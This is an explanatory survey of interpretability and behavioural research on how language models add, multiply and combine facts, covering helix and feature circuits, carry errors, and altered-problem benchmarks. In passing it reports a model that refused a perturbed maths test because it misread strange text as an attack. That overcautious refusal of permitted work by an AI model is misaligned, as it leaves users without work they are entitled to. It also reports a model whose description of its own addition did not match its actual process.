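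The circle of period 100 could supply both digits by itself. On that circle, however, 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away from 95, and a small error would be enough to confuse them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a small network: the right answer, 13, gets the highest score, but 12 and 14 also score highly. Using several periods at once fixes this. As an illustration, let each circle score a candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the correct position:

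| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The small circles of the helix rule out neighbouring numbers, so the close candidates that remain are wrong by exactly ten. Only the linear part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195.

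### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced most of this process in GPT-J. About 20 of the model's 448 attention heads matter, and 11 of these carry the helices for the two numbers to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The input to each important neuron rises and falls with the same periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced those inputs with fitted wave formulas, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

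The model takes in helices for 36 and 59 and produces a helix for 95, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric step that would combine them. They suspect that the model uses the identity above. Small transformers sometimes learn a different method with circles, nicknamed the Pizza, so finding circles doesn't establish that a model uses the Clock. The fit is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum has less effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

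It may matter even less in newer models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched for the directions in a model's activity that control its answers to sums and subtractions with results below 100. They then kept only those that best matched Fourier features. These recovered 84 per cent of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B but only 23 per cent in Gemma4-12B. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, which may partly explain the difference.

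### Two paths to 95

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which traces the sum 36 + 59 through the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. The connections between features suggest how the model might reach its answer, and the researchers check this by suppressing or swapping features in the real model. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method.

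For 36 + 59, researchers found two paths running in parallel. The first is approximate: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The second is exact but deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain each last digit exactly once. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 96, only 95 ends in 5. Likewise, any range of fewer than ten numbers that contains the right answer has no other number with the same last digit. The estimate can therefore be off by up to 4 in either direction and still lead to the right answer. Here it is 92, which is 3 below 95 and 7 above 85. If it were 89, it would be closer to 85 than to 95, and the answer would be wrong by ten.

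The model never needs to carry, because the rough path estimates the whole sum at once, including the extra ten from 6 + 9.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at other text where the 6 + 9 feature was active. One example was a table of astronomical measurements. Each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which dates from about 1960. The volume's year is 1995, or 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. In a calculation with more steps, such as (4 + 5) × 3, similar features supply an intermediate result that the model doesn't write down. This reuse is hard to explain if the model has stored whole sums, or even whole phrases.

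When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced this conversation too and found the same two paths. They think the model learned to describe addition from human descriptions, but learned to add through a separate process. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether it adds with heuristics or an algorithm.

The trace is a simplification. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes.

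### One adding machine for sums, months and hours

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. Within one cycle, it answered 82 per cent correctly for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours. The model appears to number the months, add 6 + 8 = 14 in base ten, and convert 14 into February a few layers later. It also represents the months on a circle of their own, but it does not appear to find the answer by turning August six places round that circle.

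The best evidence comes from patching in both directions. The experimenters took the activity for the sum in "6 + 8 =" from the middle of the network and inserted it into unrelated questions about months, where a sum of 14 should produce February. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they were about as accurate as the unpatched model. In the other direction, activity from the August question made a plain addition prompt produce 14. Patches from month questions gave the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. These patches never made the model name a month. Those from questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums mean March, so at this stage the model had not yet converted the sum into a month.

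Feucht and colleagues then tried to set the sum directly. They trained probes on plain addition to find the circles, then used them on questions about months, weekdays and hours to move the model's activity to the position of a different sum. The answers changed as predicted, but they had to push the activity to ten times its normal distance from the centre of each circle. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not override what happens later in the network. An effect at ten times the normal strength shows that the model can respond to these features, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them in normal use.

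Ablation fills part of that gap. In layer 18, 28 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the layer's MLP, do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it only to 86 per cent, and most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group contributes to the circle with the same period.

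These neurons may also be relevant to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. The identity for cosines requires multiplying a function of one number by a function of the other. A neuron in Llama computes two signals from its input and multiplies them. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one signal mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the number to be added, which is a natural way to get such products. But in plain addition, all 28 mix both numbers into both signals, so it is still unclear how the model combines the two numbers.

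### When partial rules make an algorithm

Two of the 28 neurons have period 2. One is active when the sum is odd, and the other only when both numbers being added are even. Switching both off makes the model give more probability to neighbours of the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues would label these neurons modulo heuristics, while Feucht and colleagues see them as one circle in a general method of addition.

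Baeumel and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two descriptions, in which heuristic neurons may be fragments of groups that each handle one digit of the answer. In Llama3-8B they found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They gave the model 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer tended to become 573. Across all their addition pairs, swapping the units group produced exactly the intended answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In a small sample of neurons, the units group included one for even answers and the hundreds group included one for answers from 900 to 999. However, the groups are large, with each digit's group containing on average about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer.

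Parts like these amount to an algorithm only if together they leave one possible answer for every input of the given kind. Exact detectors for last digits and for blocks of ten do this together, but circles of period 2, 5 and 10 do not, however exact they are, because all three give information only about the last digit.

The parts also have to be reliable, but only as a group, since a procedure can be exact even if none of its parts is. Nikankin and colleagues call single neurons heuristics in large part because each one is unreliable. In Feucht and colleagues' results, however, the outputs of a group of neurons add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the circle, and a weak neuron turns the arrow only slightly. Similarly, Claude's rough path can be off by 4 and the answer is still right.

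But a method of adding has to do more than give the right answer for every input. A full table of the sums of two numbers below 100 would always be right, but nobody would call it a method of adding, because it stores every sum separately and reuses nothing. A list of 100 last-digit pairs, combined with a rough estimate of size, covers all 10,000 sums by using each pair many times.

By this standard, the addition mechanism in these models looks like an algorithm with a small number of parts, carried out imprecisely. Its steps also follow a more definite order than the word "bag" suggests. GPT-J first moves the numbers to the equals sign, then combines them, then turns the result into an answer, and Llama needs a conversion step after the addition when it answers questions about months. The heuristics reading still holds only as a claim about precision, that the parts are inexact enough to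 sometimes favour the wrong number together. The claim is stronger outside addition. Llama3-8B got 16 per cent of multiplications wrong in the neuron study, and none of the accounts based on circles or digits explains how it multiplies.

### Explanations that fit too easily

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, to make a point about standard practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. It reports a test in which the language model BERT was given random weights, so the model had learned nothing. A simple probe of the model could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones more accurately than chance.

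Comparing a trained network with a random one catches many errors of this kind. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, partly because networks have redundant routes to the same output. Swapping activity between inputs rules out more explanations than ablation does, but one explanation's success doesn't exclude its rivals. The paper therefore recommends testing each explanation against named alternatives. Some researchers reply that a network does run one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. The paper responds that they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the others.

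The addition studies meet the easier standard, but it is less clear that they meet the harder one. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test with a shuffled helix, for example, shows that their formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything. But there are now two explanations of how models compute the last digit of a sum, a rotation in GPT-J and a stored table of digit pairs in Claude. Under either explanation, damaging the neurons with period 10 should spoil the last digit, and patching in a different last digit should change the answer accordingly. The two models may work differently, or the two teams may have described the same mechanism in different terms. One way to distinguish the explanations would be to test a model that had never seen a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9, since a rotation would still work without a stored entry for that pair.

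### New inputs, longer numbers and carries

Training text contains so many small sums that nobody can run that test on a finished model, but unusual questions come closer to it. Llama-3.1-8B often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. Feucht and colleagues took the activity from month questions it had answered wrongly and patched it into a plain addition prompt. The model then gave the correct sum (30 for the question above) in 63 per cent of interventions. It could add but had trouble turning the sum into a month. Heuristics about numbers and an algorithm in parts can both explain this, but memorised phrases cannot.

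The readings differ more for longer numbers. Column addition works at any length, but a model that relies on a helix whose largest circle has period 100, or on detectors for particular ranges, has to break a long sum into pieces. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

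Two kinds of mistake account for 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model misaligns the digits, as if it had shifted one number sideways. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, mostly makes this mistake and does better when the number of digits is a multiple of three. In the second, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

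Bie and colleagues found that the carry mistakes appear to be independent of one another. If a model fails on each borderline carry with probability p, its chance of getting all n of them right in a sum is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 82 per cent for a failure rate of 1 per cent and 20 borderline carries. One would expect this pattern if the model repeated a single procedure along the number, with a small risk of error each time. But the errors cluster at column sums of 9 and 10. Looking up each column in a table should be no less accurate at 10 than at 15, while roughly judging whether a column is big enough to carry would produce errors at 9 and 10. The models therefore seem to repeat a procedure that includes a heuristic step.

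*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) identifies such a heuristic. People add from right to left, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry. The paper finds that models look only one digit ahead. To write the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, for example, a model checks only the tens. Since 4 + 5 = 9 produces no carry on its own, it writes 3. But 7 + 5 in the units carries 1 into the tens, which then carry 1 into the hundreds, so the correct answer is 402. The heuristic fails more often when there are more than two numbers to add.

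Juan and colleagues found a result compatible with this in Gemma4-12B. They took pairs of two-digit answers with the same first digit and swapped the part of the model's activity that represents the number but has little influence on the digit about to be written. The first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6 per cent of cases the second digit changed to match the swapped-in number. The model had evidently computed the second digit before writing the first, which in a two-digit answer requires computing only one digit ahead.

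By the strict standard, a model that implements column addition should have some internal state that corresponds to the carry. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the units neurons in Llama3-8B contain it. While the model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, they inserted the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If that activity included the carry, the answer should become 582, and otherwise 572. Over 200 such pairs, answers without the carry gained clearly more probability than answers with it. The experiment addresses the dead-salmon critique because the two possibilities predicted different answers. The carry may still be represented elsewhere, or there may be no separate carry, as in Claude's rough path.

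### Sound and faulty mechanisms in the same model

All this assumes that a model has one way of doing a task, but Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, examined a case in which it has many. They gave seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, lines of Python code that needed one to four closing parentheses. The models' vocabularies have a single token for each number of parentheses, so the task is to choose the right one of four tokens. Every model was perfect when the line needed one or two parentheses, but all the GPT-2 models scored zero when it needed four.

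The researchers then tested which token each attention head and neuron favoured on its own. Most of the accurate components were accurate in only one of the four cases, and nearly all of them raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. This pattern fits a bag of heuristics well. A few components did much better. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head, which attends mainly to the first function name in the line, favoured the correct token almost 100 per cent of the time in all four cases, while the complete model averaged 96 per cent. The model contained a nearly perfect mechanism, but less reliable ones sometimes outweighed it.

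To test this, Rai and colleagues ranked the attention heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by up to 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from zero to about 100 per cent on three and four parentheses. In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100 per cent.

A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a sound method, and the model as a whole may not follow a sound method even if one of its components is sound. A component that is sound on the inputs tested may fail on others. For example, a head that can tell apart counts of one to four parentheses has not been shown to count to forty. Rai and colleagues also warn that their artificial examples may exaggerate the benefit of amplification.

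The same treatment helped less with arithmetic. It raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14 to 35 per cent, and Llama3-8B's from 74 to 80 per cent on multiplication and from 82 to 84 per cent on addition. GPT-2 XL still got no additions right, as one would expect if it had no sound addition mechanism to amplify.

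## Behavioural tests: long calculations and altered problems

Researchers can't patch or ablate a model that its developer keeps private, but they can give it problems and study its mistakes. Much of the evidence about the largest models comes from such tests. Success on new problems rules out pure memorisation. But a model using heuristics and a model running an algorithm with occasional errors would both fail more often as problems got longer, so falling accuracy can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at which problems a model gets wrong and how.

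### Calculations drawn as graphs

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential case that language models lack general procedures. They chose three compositional tasks, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where and what they own. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5, for a total of 8. Dynamic programming, a standard method, finds this by working out the best total for the last number alone, then for the last two, and so on, which gives 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8.

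They drew each solution as a graph in which each value is a point, with arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the 3 is written down and the 6 is carried. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 makes 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps.

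"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) tested language models on multi-digit multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. In early 2023, ChatGPT got 55 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 got 59 per cent. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

To test whether the models had seen too few examples, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering most pairs of numbers up to sizes such as three digits by three or four by two. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, which rules out pure memorisation, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, at a cost of about $50,000, didn't help.

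They also trained GPT-3 to write out every step of the calculation (a *chain of thought*) before its answer. It was again nearly perfect at familiar sizes and failed entirely on problems with wider or deeper graphs. This result is more damaging because a shortage of forward passes can't explain the failure when the model writes out its steps. GPT-3 had learned a way of multiplying that worked up to a certain size, and it didn't extend that method to larger problems even when the training examples spelled out the steps.

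### Right digits and wrong working

Wrong answers often had correct digits at both ends. To predict which digits a model could get without doing the whole calculation, Dziri and colleagues used a measure called relative information gain:

gain = (H(Y) − H(Y given X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the answer, X is some of the digits in the question, and H measures uncertainty. The gain is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about Y. When two three-digit numbers are multiplied, their last digits determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. Their first digits give a gain of 0.79 for the product's first digit. For the product's second and second-to-last digits, no pair of digits from the question gives a gain above about 0.1. The models learned such patterns, and also the answer's rough size and the number of zeros at its end.

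Nikankin and colleagues later found the same kinds of clue in single neurons, so the result fits a bag of heuristics well. But a faulty algorithm could also produce it, because in long multiplication the last digit takes only one step to compute, and a mistake in a middle column usually leaves the first digit unchanged.

Dziri and colleagues also checked how often the fragments of each calculation had appeared in training. For multiplication and dynamic programming, the fragments of correctly solved problems had appeared significantly more often than those of failed ones. They concluded that models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen. But the finding is a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier, such as multiplying by zero. A model learning a general procedure would probably also be most reliable at the steps it had seen most often in training.

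Their last analysis sorted the errors in the written steps into three types:

| Type of error | Inputs to the step | The step itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | right | wrong | wrong |
| Propagation | wrong | right | usually wrong |
| Restoration | right or wrong | wrong | right |

Propagation errors, in which the model performs the right operation on a wrong number from an earlier step, usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues took this as evidence that models memorise single steps but can't combine them. An at least equally natural reading is that models can combine steps, because one slip near the start of a long calculation produces many such errors even if every later step is done correctly.

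Restoration errors are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model follows an algorithm. When models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size not included in their training, 82.3 per cent of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. The model can't have obtained those answers just by following the steps it wrote. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had seen many of the products before, without the working.

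### How small errors add up

*Faith and Fate* also argues mathematically that long calculations are bound to fail. If each step has an independent chance ε of an error, all n steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula as for borderline carries. The table gives this probability as a percentage.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 37 | 0.004 |
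| 99.9% | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 99.9 | 99 | 90 |

At any fixed error rate per step, the chance of success falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. But cutting the error rate to a tenth allows ten times as many steps at the same rate of success, so one can't tell from this argument where a particular model's limit lies.

The argument that errors compound over many steps does not depend on heuristics. Dziri and colleagues note that it applies to any method that estimates each step well but imperfectly, which would include a person with pencil and paper. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes roughly 20 steps, counting nine single-digit products and the additions. A system that used the standard method and got each step right 97.4 per cent of the time would get 59 per cent of answers right, the same as GPT-4.

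The calculation assumes, first, that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model misreads one problem in a hundred, gets every step of that problem wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy per step is 99 per cent, but it also solves 99 per cent of problems, however long they are.

The other assumption is that the model never corrects itself. Dziri and colleagues partly relax this for calculations in which each step uses the last result. In a simple version of their argument, let c be the chance that a step puts a wrong value right again, and let sₙ be the chance that the value is right after n steps. Then

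sₙ = (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁)

and over many steps sₙ settles at c / (c + ε). They assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong number rarely leads back to the right one by luck. With ε at 1 per cent and c at 0.01 per cent, success sinks to about 1 per cent. But a model that checks its work doesn't depend on luck. If it catches half of its existing errors at each step, success settles at 98 per cent instead.

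### Carries in newer models

Bie and colleagues tested the assumption that borderline carries in long additions fail independently. They selected sums with exactly 15 such carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many carries a model got right before its first carry mistake. If each carry has the same chance of failing, each higher count should be rarer than the one before by the same factor. Gemma 3 27B's results matched this pattern closely. Several other models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last carry, so their errors were not fully independent.

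*The Shape of Addition* (2026) connects such mistakes to a model's internal activity. It treats a digit that is too small by 1 as a lost carry and one that is too large by 1 as a carry added by mistake. Other wrong digits correspond to more scattered regions of the activity, which suggests that they have a separate cause. This supports the view that the model follows a procedure with one weak step. However, the analysis infers the carry from the digit the model wrote and assumes that the model adds column by column, so it can't prove that the model does.

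Recent evidence on multiplication is scarcer. *Close enough?* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, on problems ranging from two digits by two to three digits by four. Accuracy fell as the number of carries grew at every problem size except the largest, which had too few problems without carries for a comparison. A product such as 40 × 22 has no carries, while 99 × 55 has three. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes long multiplication as still brittle even for the most advanced models, but the two studies it cites for this date from 2019 and 2025.

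All these results concern calculations that people would do on paper. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that a model that writes out its steps now handles the arithmetic in school word problems reliably. Its test is one of several that alter familiar problems to measure how much a model depends on having seen the originals.

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that became a standard test of language models. Its test set has 1,319 questions, and because they are public, a model may have been trained on them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, giving 50 tests of 100 questions. It also included harder versions with one or two extra clauses, such as a discount on bills over $10, and a version with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect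 the answer. All the models were given eight solved examples and wrote out their steps. The table shows the percentage of questions that selected models got right.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74 | 75 | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 87 | 79 | 68 | 42 | 22 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82 | 65 | 45 | 22 |
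| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 94 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 95 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasised that most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and that scores varied from one set of 100 to the next. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

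Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that many of these differences could be due to chance. If a model had a 79 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues report a spread of 3.0 points for Gemma2-9B, so chance alone could explain the variation. The score on the original questions, the baseline for the reported drop, also comes from only 100 questions. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

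They reject the assumptions, however. They argue that something that truly understood a question would get it right every time, whatever the names, so anyone who treats each answer as a coin toss has already conceded that the model doesn't understand. To test this, they took only the questions that Gemma2-9B had got right in the original wording and changed nothing but the names. The model failed some of them. These failures are evidence against an exact procedure, but a sound procedure with occasional slips would also produce them.

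Arithmetic errors also explain part of the drop. The new versions have slightly larger numbers, and the share of correct equations in Gemma2-9B's written steps fell from 98.9 to 98.3 per cent. If a solution contained four such equations, the chance of getting them all right would fall from about 96 to 93 per cent, which would account for roughly two of the eight points the model lost.

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect, and chance can't explain it. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models solved versions of the same problem without the clause didn't restore performance for most of those tested this way. The models seem to have used a heuristic from school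 exercises, where every number in the question usually matters. Their arithmetic after the misreading was correct, so the heuristic affected how they understood the question rather than how they calculated. Some of the questions are also odd enough to mislead a person, such as one that asks how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them.

Later models are much less fragile on such tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Adding distracting material caused a collapse in accuracy only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models largely handled changes of format and wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 alterations to harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Every model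 handled changes of vocabulary relatively well, and closed commercial models generally handled the rest. Models with downloadable weights did worse, and Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model scored zero on some versions with distorted text. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 points on average, but this is not evidence about how it reasons, because it apparently misclassified the strange text as an attack and refused to answer.

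*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* compared methods on GSM-Symbolic and found that the least robust was one in which the model translates the problem into a program, which a computer then runs. Running the program prevents calculation errors, but the answer will still be wrong if the model has misunderstood the question.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of problems rather than the numbers, so that the method changed too. In one of their 11 tasks, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, for example, you carry when a column reaches 9. To add 36 and 58, you add 6 and 8 to get fourteen, which is one nine and five, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 105.

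A model might fail only because it hadn't understood the instruction, so they also asked for the number that follows a given number in each base. GPT-4's scores, in per cent, were:

| Base | Next number | Addition | Addition, asked to reason step by step | The same, with 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98 | 82 | 60 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 23 | 39 | 88 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 11 | 91 | 38 | 57 | 87 |
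| 16 | 100 | 63 | 74 | 89 |

Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 judged whether chess openings were legal with 88 per cent accuracy, but this fell to 54 per cent when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Guessing would get 50 per cent. Its accuracy at predicting the output of Python programs fell from 74 to 25 per cent when lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered tasks may be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, for instance, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much better in base 8, which is common in computing, than in base 9, which is rare. The same holds for bases 16 and 11. A general procedure that took the base as an input, with some noise in its steps, should be about equally accurate in both bases of each pair. Comparisons between common and rare versions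 of a task are therefore better evidence against general procedures than falling accuracy on longer problems.

However, these results are not evidence against algorithms in the narrower sense. The test measures how widely a method applies, so an exact method that works in only one base would fail it, just as a bag of heuristics would. For example, a model that finds last digits on a circle of period 10 may have an exact method for base 10 that does not work in base 9.

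Giving GPT-4 sixteen solved examples raised its accuracy in base 9 from 39 to 88 per cent, though the examples can't have covered more than a small share of the possible sums. GPT-4 evidently already had much of what it needed for base 9, but the plain instruction hadn't brought it out. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

### Likely and unlikely answers

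In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models learn by predicting Internet text, their accuracy should depend on how common a task is, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text and, to a lesser degree, how probable the question is. If a task has one correct answer that follows from fixed rules, none of these factors would affect a system that applied the rules correctly. They tested their prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 11 tasks.

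One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. The size of the cipher's shift also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

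That answer is fluent and begins with the right letter, but otherwise has little to do with the message. One would expect this if a weak decoding process and a strong preference for likely English both raised the scores of possible words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favour the right word over another by 100 to 1, but the other word is 1,000 times more likely in that place. The wrong word then wins by 10 to 1. If decoding were exact, the evidence from the letters would outweigh any preference for likely text. The effect of probability therefore shows that the decoding is unreliable, but not what it consists of, since a noisy algorithm could be influenced in the same way.

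McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which models make mistakes so that they could measure what makes mistakes more common. Their scores therefore don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They also left aside the training that models receive after learning to predict text. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, which had such training specifically for reasoning. o1 did substantially better on many of the tasks but was still more accurate when the answer or the task was common.

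Writing out the steps doesn't remove the effect either. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes a controlled study by Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) in which the success of written reasoning depended on the probability of the output, memorisation from training and the complexity of each step. These influences can operate together, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

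### Slips and missing rules

Models' failures on simple tasks have been poor predictors of their performance on hard ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts a much-publicised "accuracy collapse" on puzzles with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with an OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in May 2026. A model can make the kinds of mistakes Dziri and McCoy described and still complete very long arguments, as long as its mistakes are rare enough or it finds and corrects them.

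Repeated attempts can help distinguish a slip from a missing rule. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes an experiment that gives each model 32 attempts at every arithmetic problem, in base 10 and the less familiar base 7, and records the share of problems it never solves. A model that runs a 100-step procedure with 99 per cent accuracy per step fails 63 per cent of its first attempts, but if its attempts are independent, it fails all 32 on fewer than one problem in a million. A model that lacks a necessary rule should keep failing, and one whose heuristics favour a particular wrong answer should keep giving that answer. An occasional success is less informative, because heuristics that support two answers almost equally will sometimes produce the right one.

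## Joining two facts without writing the first one down

If someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and allows only a one-word answer, the model has to connect two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. It can't write "Texas" and read it back, so it has to use *latent reasoning*, which means reasoning inside forward passes without writing out intermediate steps. Researchers call this a two-hop question, which is about the simplest kind of compositional task. They call Texas, which links the two facts, the bridge.

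A model could arrive at Austin in several ways. It might have memorised a sentence that contains the answer. It might combine two associations, with "Dallas" raising the logits of words that often appear near it, such as Houston and Austin, and "capital" raising those of Paris, Sacramento and Austin. Austin would then have the highest logit because both words raise it. This would be a small bag of heuristics that never uses the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Or the model might first identify Texas as the state and then use that to look up the capital.

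### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Press and colleagues introduced the *compositionality gap*, a measure of how often models fail to connect facts. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only questions for which it can answer both parts separately. Suppose a model can name the state for each of 100 cities and the capital of each of those states. If it gives the right capital for only 60 of the cities when asked directly, its gap is 40 per cent. Press and colleagues found that as models grew, they improved faster on single facts than on combinations, so the gap did not shrink.

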